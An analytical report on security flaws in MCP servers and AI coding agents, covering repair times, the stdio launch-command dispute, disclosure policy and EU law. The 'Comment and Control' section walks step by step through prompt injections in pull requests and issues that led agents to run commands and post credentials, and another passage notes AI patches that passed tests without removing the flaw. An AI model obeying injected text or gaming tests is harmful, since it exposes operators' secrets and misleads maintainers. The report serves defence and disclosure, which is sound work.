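In 43 of the 53 cases (81%), the server let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. These taint-style flaws, as security researchers call them, have well-known remedies, such as parameterised queries for SQL injection. Forty of the 53 flaws were triggered when the model called a tool and filled in its arguments.

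He and colleagues published a smaller dataset in November 2026, with 24 CVEs disclosed up to February. Official ratings put 14 at critical severity and seven at high. In 18 cases, the software failed to check its input properly. Eleven of the flaws were in servers, eight in clients and five in developer kits, so an operator who updates only the servers will miss some fixes.

One of the client-side flaws was in Orval, a program that generates code from a description of an online service. Anyone who controlled the description could insert code that ran on the developer's machine, with no language model involved. Orval's developers fixed this in version 7.18.0, but another Orval flaw in the dataset required version 8.0.2.

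Both teams searched public records for the term "MCP" up to February 2026, so they probably found many of the same flaws, and their datasets do not independently confirm each other. The teams also made different choices about what to include. Shi and colleagues kept 35 flaws in open-source servers from 116 records, while He and colleagues kept 24 flaws from 119 records and placed only 11 of those in servers. With samples this small, such choices can change the percentages considerably. Neither dataset includes flaws that developers fixed quietly or that nobody has found.

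### How long fixes take

Maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues studied. The fixes took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report, and attackers could read about the flaws during that time. Fixes changed an average of 203.6 lines of code across 3.3 files.

The other 12 flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Maintainers had replied to nine of those reports without fixing the flaw and had not replied to the other three. The 37.3-day average excludes these 12 flaws. Even if maintainers had fixed them all on the last day of the study, the average for the whole set would have been about 50 days.

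Shi and colleagues give only averages, which a few very slow or very large repairs can raise a lot, so their figures do not show how long a typical fix takes. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 221 fixes for MCP server bugs, most of them unrelated to security. The average fix changed 611 lines, but the median was 59. The average time from report to fix was 195 hours (about eight days), but the median was about 50 hours. If the times for security fixes were equally uneven, half of those flaws would have been fixed within about ten days.

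Published fixes can also fail, and four of the 41 repaired flaws (9.8%) were still exploitable. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. Shi and colleagues describe an incomplete patch for Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into a simple text format. Its tool accepted any web address, so an attacker could use it to fetch pages from the server's private network. The patch restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses and blocked private ones, but a commenter pointed out that the new check had the same gaps as the project it was based on. An operator who had installed the update would have had little reason to suspect that the flaw remained.

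He and colleagues did not test whether the patches in their dataset work, and relied on the vendors' descriptions of them.

### An estimate of one operator's exposure

These repair times allow a rough estimate of how many known flaws an operator has at any given moment:

average number of open flaws = flaws disclosed per year × days each stays open ÷ 365

Suppose an operator runs 20 MCP servers, each with an average of 0.5 disclosed flaws a year, or ten a year in total. Maintainers take 37.3 days to fix each flaw, and the operator takes another 14 days to install the update. Each flaw is open for 51.3 days, so the operator has an average of 10 × 51.3 ÷ 365, or about 1.4, open flaws at any time. If disclosures come at random times, at least one flaw is open about 75% of the time.

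The 0.5 flaws and 14 days are assumptions, since neither study measured how often a typical server has a flaw or how quickly operators update. It is right to use the average repair time in this formula, even if a few slow fixes raise it, because a flaw that stays open for a year adds to the total all year.

| Change to the example | Days each flaw stays open | Average number of open flaws |
|---|---|---|
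| None | 51.3 | 1.4 |
| Fixes take effect immediately, as on a hosted service | 37.3 | 1.0 |
| Maintainers fix flaws in 10 days | 24.0 | 0.7 |
| The operator runs 10 servers | 51.3 | 0.7 |
| 12 in 53 flaws have no fix, as in the study | At least 60.6 | At least 1.7 |

Installing updates immediately removes only about a quarter of the exposure, because most of the delay comes before a fix exists. Removing ten servers halves the exposure, and an operator can do that without waiting for anyone. He et al. recommend keeping an inventory of all MCP components and their versions, and switching off unused high-risk tools.

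An open flaw may not lead to an attack, because the attacker has to reach the vulnerable tool, and a server in a sandbox may hold nothing worth stealing. But the estimate counts only publicly reported flaws.

### Shielding a server that has no patch

Shi and colleagues propose a temporary protection for servers without a patch. Their system, SpellSmith, leaves the server's code alone and changes what the model reads about its tools:

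1. It examines each tool's name, description and inputs to estimate which sensitive operations the tool can perform, which inputs an attacker might control and which types of flaw are likely.
2. It adds this information to the tool's description, along with rules about which requests the model should refuse.
3. Before each call, it asks the model to reconsider the user's request, the chosen tool and the proposed arguments. The model can then cancel or change the call.

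Most tool descriptions contain no such guidance. Of the 1,856 tools the researchers collected, only 7% had descriptions that mentioned security restrictions or misuse.

The evaluation of SpellSmith used 792 malicious prompts based on real flaws. It covered only one model, GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt.

| Tool description | Without the reconsideration step | With it |
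|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the type SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With the full system, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Reconsideration alone reduced the success rate from 56.61% to 2.19%. A warning about the wrong flaw also worked much better than a general one. A warning's specificity may therefore matter more than its accuracy, which is useful if nobody has found the actual flaw yet.

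The researchers did not test SpellSmith on harmless requests, so its false positive rate is unknown. That rate matters for tools whose normal job looks dangerous, such as one that runs commands or fetches web pages. A model that refused every call would have scored 0% in this test. The paper's introduction mentions tests of robustness against adversarial attacks, but the paper reports no results. The prompts used ten known ways of getting around a model's safety training, while an adaptive attacker would write prompts to get past the reconsideration step.

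SpellSmith also works only if the attack goes through the model. A malicious web page that uses DNS rebinding can send requests directly to the server, and tool descriptions have no effect on those requests. The flaw remains in the code, so operators still need the patch once it exists. Until then, they could use SpellSmith on servers they cannot do without and switch off the vulnerable tool on the others.

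### AI finds flaws faster than maintainers fix them

AI has made finding flaws much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. The company also uses those models to search open-source projects, from the Linux kernel to office programs, and publishes the results on a dashboard. Few of these projects relate to agents, but the figures show what happens when maintainers receive many reports at once.

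Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Many of the flaws were reported recently, so maintainers may still fix a good part of them. According to the dashboard, a published patch also may not be widely installed.

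Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, gives a less favourable count. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security company VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that the 217 are part of the 629 patched flaws. The 629 figure is the better measure of repairs because it includes every fix maintainers have released. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

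Maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so the 217 fixes should not be measured against every finding. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the record look much worse by comparing the fixes with all 37,966 findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these findings as every crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone had checked them.

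Checking the findings is slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had assessed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. Maintainers have to spend time on every false report, which can delay real fixes.

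AI can also write patches, but someone has to check those too. Taraghi and colleagues built a repair agent for MCP servers and tried it on 60 real bugs. It fixed 34 on the first attempt and 41 within three. The agent could run the same test the researchers used to judge its work, but a maintainer dealing with a new flaw rarely has such a test ready.

Security flaws in complex software proved harder to patch. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious CVEs. Few patches met their standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often closed some routes and left others open, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose difficult cases, and newer models have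 since replaced both that they tested.

Maintainers will also soon have less time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the limit between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for others. The change, announced in November, applies to reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic says other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so a report no longer stays secret for months. VulnCheck's figures fit this explanation. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, although some may be repeat findings by Anthropic's own models.

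The 30-day limit would apply to most of the flaws in He and colleagues' dataset. If maintainers of MCP servers kept taking 37.3 days on average, details of many flaws would become public before a fix existed. Anthropic intends to include a proposed patch with its private reports where possible, and these may get a faster response than the public reports in that study. Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadline. Some serious flaws were still unpublished after 90 days, and it gave the maintainers another 30.

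Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. An operator who updates within 14 days would have the patch before then. But anyone can read the changes to an open-source project as soon as the maintainer publishes them, and a skilled attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the fix.

The new policy makes an exception for flaws that require a change to a specification. Anthropic accepts that developers cannot always fix these in 30 or 45 days, and will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

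## Flaws that no single party will or can patch

Anthropic's exception for specification flaws helps only when the vendor agrees that the specification is flawed. In January 2026, OX Security reported a problem in MCP to Anthropic, and Anthropic replied that the protocol was working as intended.

### How MCP starts a local server

The client starts an MCP server on the operator's own machine by running a command (a program's name and its arguments) from the client's configuration. It then exchanges messages with the new program over stdio (standard input and output), the text channels that operating systems give every program.

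The client runs the configured command without first checking that it will start an MCP server. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* explains that if the command does something else, the opening exchange of messages fails and the client gets an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who controls the configuration can therefore run any program, such as one that copies passwords, with the client's privileges.

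This matters little while operators write their own configuration, since they can run any program they like anyway. The trouble described in OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April, comes from products that let other people influence the command. OX demonstrated several ways to do this:

- LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, has a settings page for adding MCP servers. A visitor could get a session token without logging in, add a "server" and run a command on the host.
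- Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers on its settings page, but its software still accepted local ones. A user with an account could alter the request in transit and make Letta's production servers run a command.
- Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. OX got past this check in one step by putting its command in the arguments of a permitted program.
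- Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, let the agent edit the configuration file. Text on a malicious website could lead the agent to add a server, which Windsurf then started without asking the user.

OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although in OX Security's technical account the victim first visits the site and copies a prompt from it.

OX estimates that the problem affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. The download figure is a poor measure of how many people are at risk. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic's Python kit accounts for 73 million downloads, LiteLLM for 57 million and FastMCP for 22 million, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the kit, so one installation can count twice, and a copy of the kit is dangerous only inside a product that lets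 outsiders set the command. The strongest evidence is that OX ran commands on six live platforms.

### What OX asked for and how Anthropic answered

OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

1. Clients would start only servers declared in a manifest, instead of running any command they receive.
2. The official kits would block high-risk programs by default.
3. Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before they could use changeable arguments in a launch command.
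4. Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

A fix to the kits would have reached far more products than the 30 or so separate reports that OX sent to individual projects. But OX's argument that it would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users" is too optimistic, because the fix would have reached operators only after developers had updated their own products, as with the DNS rebinding fix.

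Anthropic declined to change the protocol. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, the company calls the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. OX adds that Anthropic considers checking input the developer's job. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this fuller account comes from OX, and that Anthropic had put only the word "expected" on record. Anthropic did not object to OX publishing its findings.

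Anthropic gave MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, it still maintains the official kits. The project's security policy takes the same position as Anthropic. It states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", that the stdio channel is not a sandbox, and that anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic responded to OX's first report by adding a warning to the policy that developers should use stdio with caution, but it did not change the code.

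Several other companies gave OX much the same answer. LangChain said that application authors must check untrusted input, and FastMCP said that the specification calls for starting a program. bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, says their core argument is that a universal standard should be flexible and put few limits on what developers can run.

### The argument that running a chosen program is normal

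In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) accepts that OX's research is sound and that the downstream products had real bugs, but rejects the claim that MCP itself is vulnerable. Hirschberg co-founded ARMO, which also sells security software.

Many developer tools run commands stored in files. Since about 2015, Jupyter, a program for interactive notebooks, has started its language engines from a command in a JSON file, much as MCP starts servers. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation. Hirschberg also points to a VS Code setting that runs a project's command on the developer's machine when the folder opens, without any approval. By comparison, Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each MCP server and then need a restart.

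Git illustrates Hirschberg's distinction between a flaw and intended behaviour. It runs scripts called hooks at set moments, and nobody considers that a flaw. CVE-2024-32002, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, was a flaw because it let untrusted input reach a place whose contents Git runs: a crafted repository could write its own script into the hooks folder while someone was copying the repository. By the same reasoning, LangFlow and Windsurf had vulnerabilities and the MCP kits did not.

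Hirschberg's distinction fits most of OX's evidence, because each attack needed a product that let an outsider reach the launch command. Flowise fits less easily, because its developers checked the input, as Anthropic says they should, and the check failed. flyingpenguin, who promotes a competing gateway, takes this as proof that checking input cannot be left to developers.

But Flowise also counts against OX's proposal for a list of permitted programs. Flowise had such a list, and one in the official kits would have the same gap unless it also restricted the arguments. That would be difficult, because operators commonly start MCP servers with npx, a program whose purpose is to fetch and run packages. The manifest is a better idea, because outsiders could choose among declared servers but could not supply a new command. A product can do this without waiting for Anthropic. The security company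 Cantina advises developers to let users pick from a catalogue of approved servers while the product looks up the command.

The "dangerous mode" would have been the easiest of the four changes. It would not protect a product whose developer switches it on and forgets to check the input, but it would make the risk visible to developers while they write the code, which a sentence in a security policy does not. Some existing programs would stop working until their developers added the setting. That seems a small drawback, and Anthropic's refusal is hardest to defend on this point.

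Hirschberg thinks agents have made all such files more dangerous. Developers used to write or review them, but an agent can now edit one after reading a malicious web page. Hirschberg recommends the approach used by direnv, a tool that loads project settings. Direnv records a hash of the file when the user approves it and asks for approval again after any edit. Fogel recommends fingerprinting tool descriptions in the same way.

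### Separate fixes for separate products

With no change to the kits, each product needed its own fix. OX's April list of ten CVEs had this status:

| Product | Who could reach the launch command | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | Patched |
| Bisheng | A logged-in user, but anyone could register | Patched |
| DocsGPT | Someone who altered a network request | Patched |
| Upsonic | Someone who used a permitted program's arguments | Warning added |
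| Windsurf | The author of a web page that the agent read | Reported |
| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Someone who had not logged in | Reported |

Three of the ten listed flaws had a patch, but the one for DocsGPT may not have protected people who ran their own copy. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* notes a fix on the official website but still lists version 0.15.0, then the latest, as affected. LangFlow is not in the list because it had no CVE, although OX rated its flaw critical and found 915 copies open to the internet. OX reported that flaw on 11 January, and LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledged it directly 66 days later.

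The advisory also lists projects that rejected OX's reports, including the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini-CLI. Some argued that their product is meant to run code, and others said they run it in a sandbox. OX concedes that a sandbox keeps an attacker away from other users' data, but says the attacker can still use the computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

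Among coding agents, Windsurf got a CVE because it changed its configuration without asking the user. Reports about the others were rejected because those agents asked for at least one approval, though OX objects that people could give it without knowing what the change contained. Cursor had earlier lacked this safeguard. Cantina describes an advisory in which Cursor disclosed that a prompt injection could add an MCP server to its configuration, and Cursor fixed this by making the agent ask before editing such files.

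*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) already required clients that install local MCP servers with one click to show the exact, full command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user to agree. This rule does little for Windsurf, where the user never clicked to install anything, or for LangFlow, where the attacker filled in the form. Delimarsky also acknowledges that people may approve a malicious command despite the warning.

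### Comment and Control

In the launch dispute, OX at least published its findings and obtained CVEs for some products. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent learned less about "Comment and Control", a set of attacks that the security engineer Aonan Guan named while working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. All three coding agents run in GitHub Actions, read text from issues or pull requests and can reach credentials.

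Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for security flaws. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, describes the attack:

1. The attacker opens a pull request with instructions in its title.
2. The agent starts automatically and reads the title as part of its task.
3. It follows the instructions, runs a command and collects the credentials available to the job.
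4. It reports them as a "security finding", which the workflow posts as a comment.
5. The attacker reads the comment, then changes the title to something harmless and deletes the evidence.

A fake section of "trusted" content led the Gemini agent to post its own access key in an issue. Copilot had three further protections (environment filtering, secret scanning and restricted network access), but Guan got past them all. In the Copilot attack, the attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, which someone at the victim's organisation then had to assign to Copilot.

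Some repositories with such an agent were more exposed than others. According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a repository. That default does not cover every trigger, including issues, which do not come from forks.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid. Anthropic gave Guan $100 in November 2025, after raising the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. When Lyons wrote about the attacks in April, none of the companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory.

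Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their software to a vulnerable version. These users depend on advisories to learn when to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that vulnerability scanners will not flag a problem that has no CVE.

According to a later update from Guan in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective instructions to the system prompt and Anthropic blocked one tool that the attack had used. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, but did not attempt a full bypass. Anthropic also warned in its documentation that the agent is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommended that a maintainer approve every outside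 contribution before the agent runs.

GitHub has since addressed the underlying arrangement more directly in Agentic Workflows, which keep credentials away from the agent. Operators who still run the older kinds of job do not get that protection until they move to Agentic Workflows.

### Vulnerability, delivery method or lasting weakness

The vendors' silence is partly due to disagreement about what prompt injection is. The CWE catalogue, which classifies the mistakes that lead to software flaws, has an entry for programs that build a prompt without making the input safe. According to its guidance, indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, which is misplaced trust in a third-party source. Individual products can also get a CVE, and the one for Windsurf describes "a prompt injection vulnerability". On this view, a vendor should handle an injection like any other flaw, with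 an identifier, a list of affected versions and a fix.

No version of a language model is immune to prompt injection. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, each model would need a new CVE whenever someone found a new wording that worked, and none of those CVEs could list a version that fixes the problem.

Others treat injection as a delivery method, much as a phishing email delivers an attack on a company without being a flaw in the company's mail program. On this view, the flaw is whatever the deceived agent was able to do, which in Windsurf's case was changing the configuration without approval. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE programme, partly support this view. They describe a draft guide to when AI flaws should receive CVEs, and the group behind it found that most problems lie in the applications built around models, not in the models. Treating injection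 as a delivery method gives a vendor something specific to fix and disclose. But it can also place too little responsibility on the company that trained the model, because a model that follows strangers' instructions less often makes every application built on it safer.

GitHub called Guan's finding a known architectural limitation, which implies that prompt injection is a lasting weakness. Guan agrees that the problem is architectural and describes the malicious text as "context that the agent is designed to process". David C likewise advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A vendor that accepts this view should keep telling customers which uses are unsafe and how often attacks succeed, instead of announcing a fix. However, vendors could also use the phrase "known limitation" as a reason to tell customers nothing.

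Written warnings already affect which flaws get a CVE. Vulners, a vulnerability database, records that the body responsible for CVE-2026-35022 rejected it because Claude Code's help text described the behaviour and said to use that mode only in trusted folders. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* marks a related Claude Code entry, on crafted file paths that could run commands, as disputed. A clear warning helps people who read it before setting up the software, but those who installed it a year earlier have no reason to reread the help text. A scanner could alert them to a new CVE.

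For an operator, it matters less which of these words is correct than whether the vendor's change still works once the attacker has deceived the model:

| Product | What the vendor changed | Does it still work if the model obeys the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent needs approval to edit MCP configuration | Yes, unless the user approves the edit |
| Claude Code Security Review | The agent can no longer use one tool | Only against attacks that need that tool |
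| Gemini CLI Action | The system prompt contains more protective instructions | No |

Cursor's change belongs in an ordinary advisory, because the vendor can name the version that contains it and an operator can check that the agent now asks. Anthropic's change also has a version, and not hearing about it left users of the old one worse off, even if the fix was partial. Google could have announced its new instructions too, but calling the problem "fixed" would have misled people. Its advisory should have stated that the old version was easier to attack and that the new one could still leak its key. A CVE entry alone has little room for that, so the vendor also needs to publish which permissions the agent should not have.

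### Retraining a model as a patch

A company can also respond to an injection by training its model on similar attacks or by updating the classifier that screens what the model reads. In some ways this resembles a patch, because someone reports a failure and the company releases a version that behaves better. If the company hosts the model, every customer gets the change at once.

A patch for a command injection flaw typically changes the code so that the program no longer treats input as a command. If the patch is correct, the attack fails every time. Retraining a model instead changes the probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack works on 5% of independent attempts, and retraining cuts this to 0.5%. The attacker now needs 139 attempts, rather than 14, for a better-than-even chance of at least one success. That is a real improvement, particularly if each attempt risks discovery,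 but an attacker who can file issues automatically may hardly notice it.

Fixes to a model are also harder to test than patches to code. A maintainer can often check a patch by running the original attack and reading the changed lines, although some published fixes for MCP flaws have failed. A model has no changed lines to read, so a tester has to estimate how often attacks succeed. To be 95% confident that a particular kind of attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts that all fail. That result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

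Retraining can also change behaviour that didn't need fixing. A model trained to resist instructions in files may refuse to follow a project's installation guide, and a stricter classifier may block more harmless bug reports. Ordinary software patches have side effects too, but developers can usually confine a change to one function. Operators who depend on an agent should therefore repeat security tests and everyday tasks after a model update.

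For the same reason, operators can learn less from a model's version number than from a server's. They can usually tell from a server's version number whether it contains a patch, but Nguyen and colleagues found in INFUSE that newer models are not reliably harder to hijack than older ones. Some companies let customers choose between a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the latest version. The fixed version keeps its known weaknesses, while the model behind the name can change without the operator testing it. If a model's weights are public, anyone can keep running an old copy, and the company cannot withdraw it.

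A company can update a classifier quickly without retraining the agent's model, which makes classifiers a practical way to stop a wave of similar attacks. Sentry's filter for a single string was a very crude example. Such an update gives developers time to limit the agent's permissions, which they still need to do.

### How MCP's documents divide the work

No company controls the model, the client, the servers and the permissions together. MCP's specification and security policy give each party part of the work:

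| Party | What the documents expect |
|---|---|
| Server developer | Sanitise what the tools return |
| Client developer | Show the command before a one-click installation and get approval; treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted |
| Maintainers of the official kits | Fix implementation bugs and coordinate fixes across programming languages |
| Whoever deploys a local server with reduced privileges | Enforce the isolation |

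The kits often copy the same design, so if one team published a fix early, attackers could use it to find the flaw in the kits for other languages. Under the security policy, the team that receives a report checks whether it affects the other kits, so that all the teams can release fixes together. Reports about the specification go to its maintainers.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) do sometimes change it to make an attack harder. The version dated 28 July 2026 deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register itself automatically with an authorisation service. MCP's *Security best practices* explains that attackers could combine this feature with an MCP proxy's fixed identity and a stored record of earlier consent to gain access to another company's service without the user's proper permission. The guidance warns that some proxy servers remain open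 to the attack, because deprecating a feature does not remove it from software already in use.

The July version's header for tool names helps the operator enforce rules at a gateway, but the protocol does not enforce any itself. It cannot stop a client that ignores an annotation or a server that does not sanitise its output. Enforcement was already largely left to clients and servers before the July version. Delimarsky's requirements for clients, for example, date from 2025.

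This arrangement is reasonable for a communication standard and follows the end-to-end argument fairly closely. Its weak point is the combination of tools that Willison warned about. Such a combination can be dangerous even when every server in it meets its obligations, and the documents leave the operator to recognise the danger.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

MCP's policy binds only the project itself. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, makes manufacturers legally responsible for handling vulnerabilities in their products. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and can connect to a device or network, with exceptions for sectors that have their own rules, such as medical devices. A cloud service falls under the Act only if the manufacturer designed it as part of such a product and the product can't perform one of its functions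 without it. The Act therefore applies more clearly to a coding agent that people install than to one that runs entirely on a website.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition does not exclude intended behaviour, so a manufacturer could not settle the matter just by calling a weakness "by design". It could still argue that the weakness lies in how a customer configured the product, roughly as GitHub's defenders did about GitLost.

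Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products already on the market. They must send a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

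Most of the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, fix new flaws without delay, and normally provide free security updates for at least five years. After releasing an update, they must publish what it fixed, which versions were affected and how serious the flaw was. Products that reached the market before that date are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

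Even if the reporting duty had already applied, it would not have required any of the three vendors to disclose Comment and Control, because researchers found the flaws and there was no known attack by criminals. But from December 2027, the duty to publish fixed flaws should cover a change such as Anthropic's removal of a tool, provided that the product falls under the Act. It is much less clear whether Google's extra instructions to its model would count as a security update, and regulators may have to decide.

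In the dispute over MCP's launch command, the Act, like Anthropic, puts most of the burden on companies that build commercial products from other people's software. They must check those components, including open-source ones. If they find a vulnerability, they must report it to the maintainer and deal with it in their own product, even if the maintainer replies that the behaviour is expected. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

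The Act places lighter duties on stewards, organisations that support open-source software without selling it, and exempts them from these fines. The Linux Foundation body that now hosts MCP may well be a steward. A hobbyist who publishes a free MCP server has no duties under the Act, so an operator who installs it cannot count on anyone being legally obliged to fix it.
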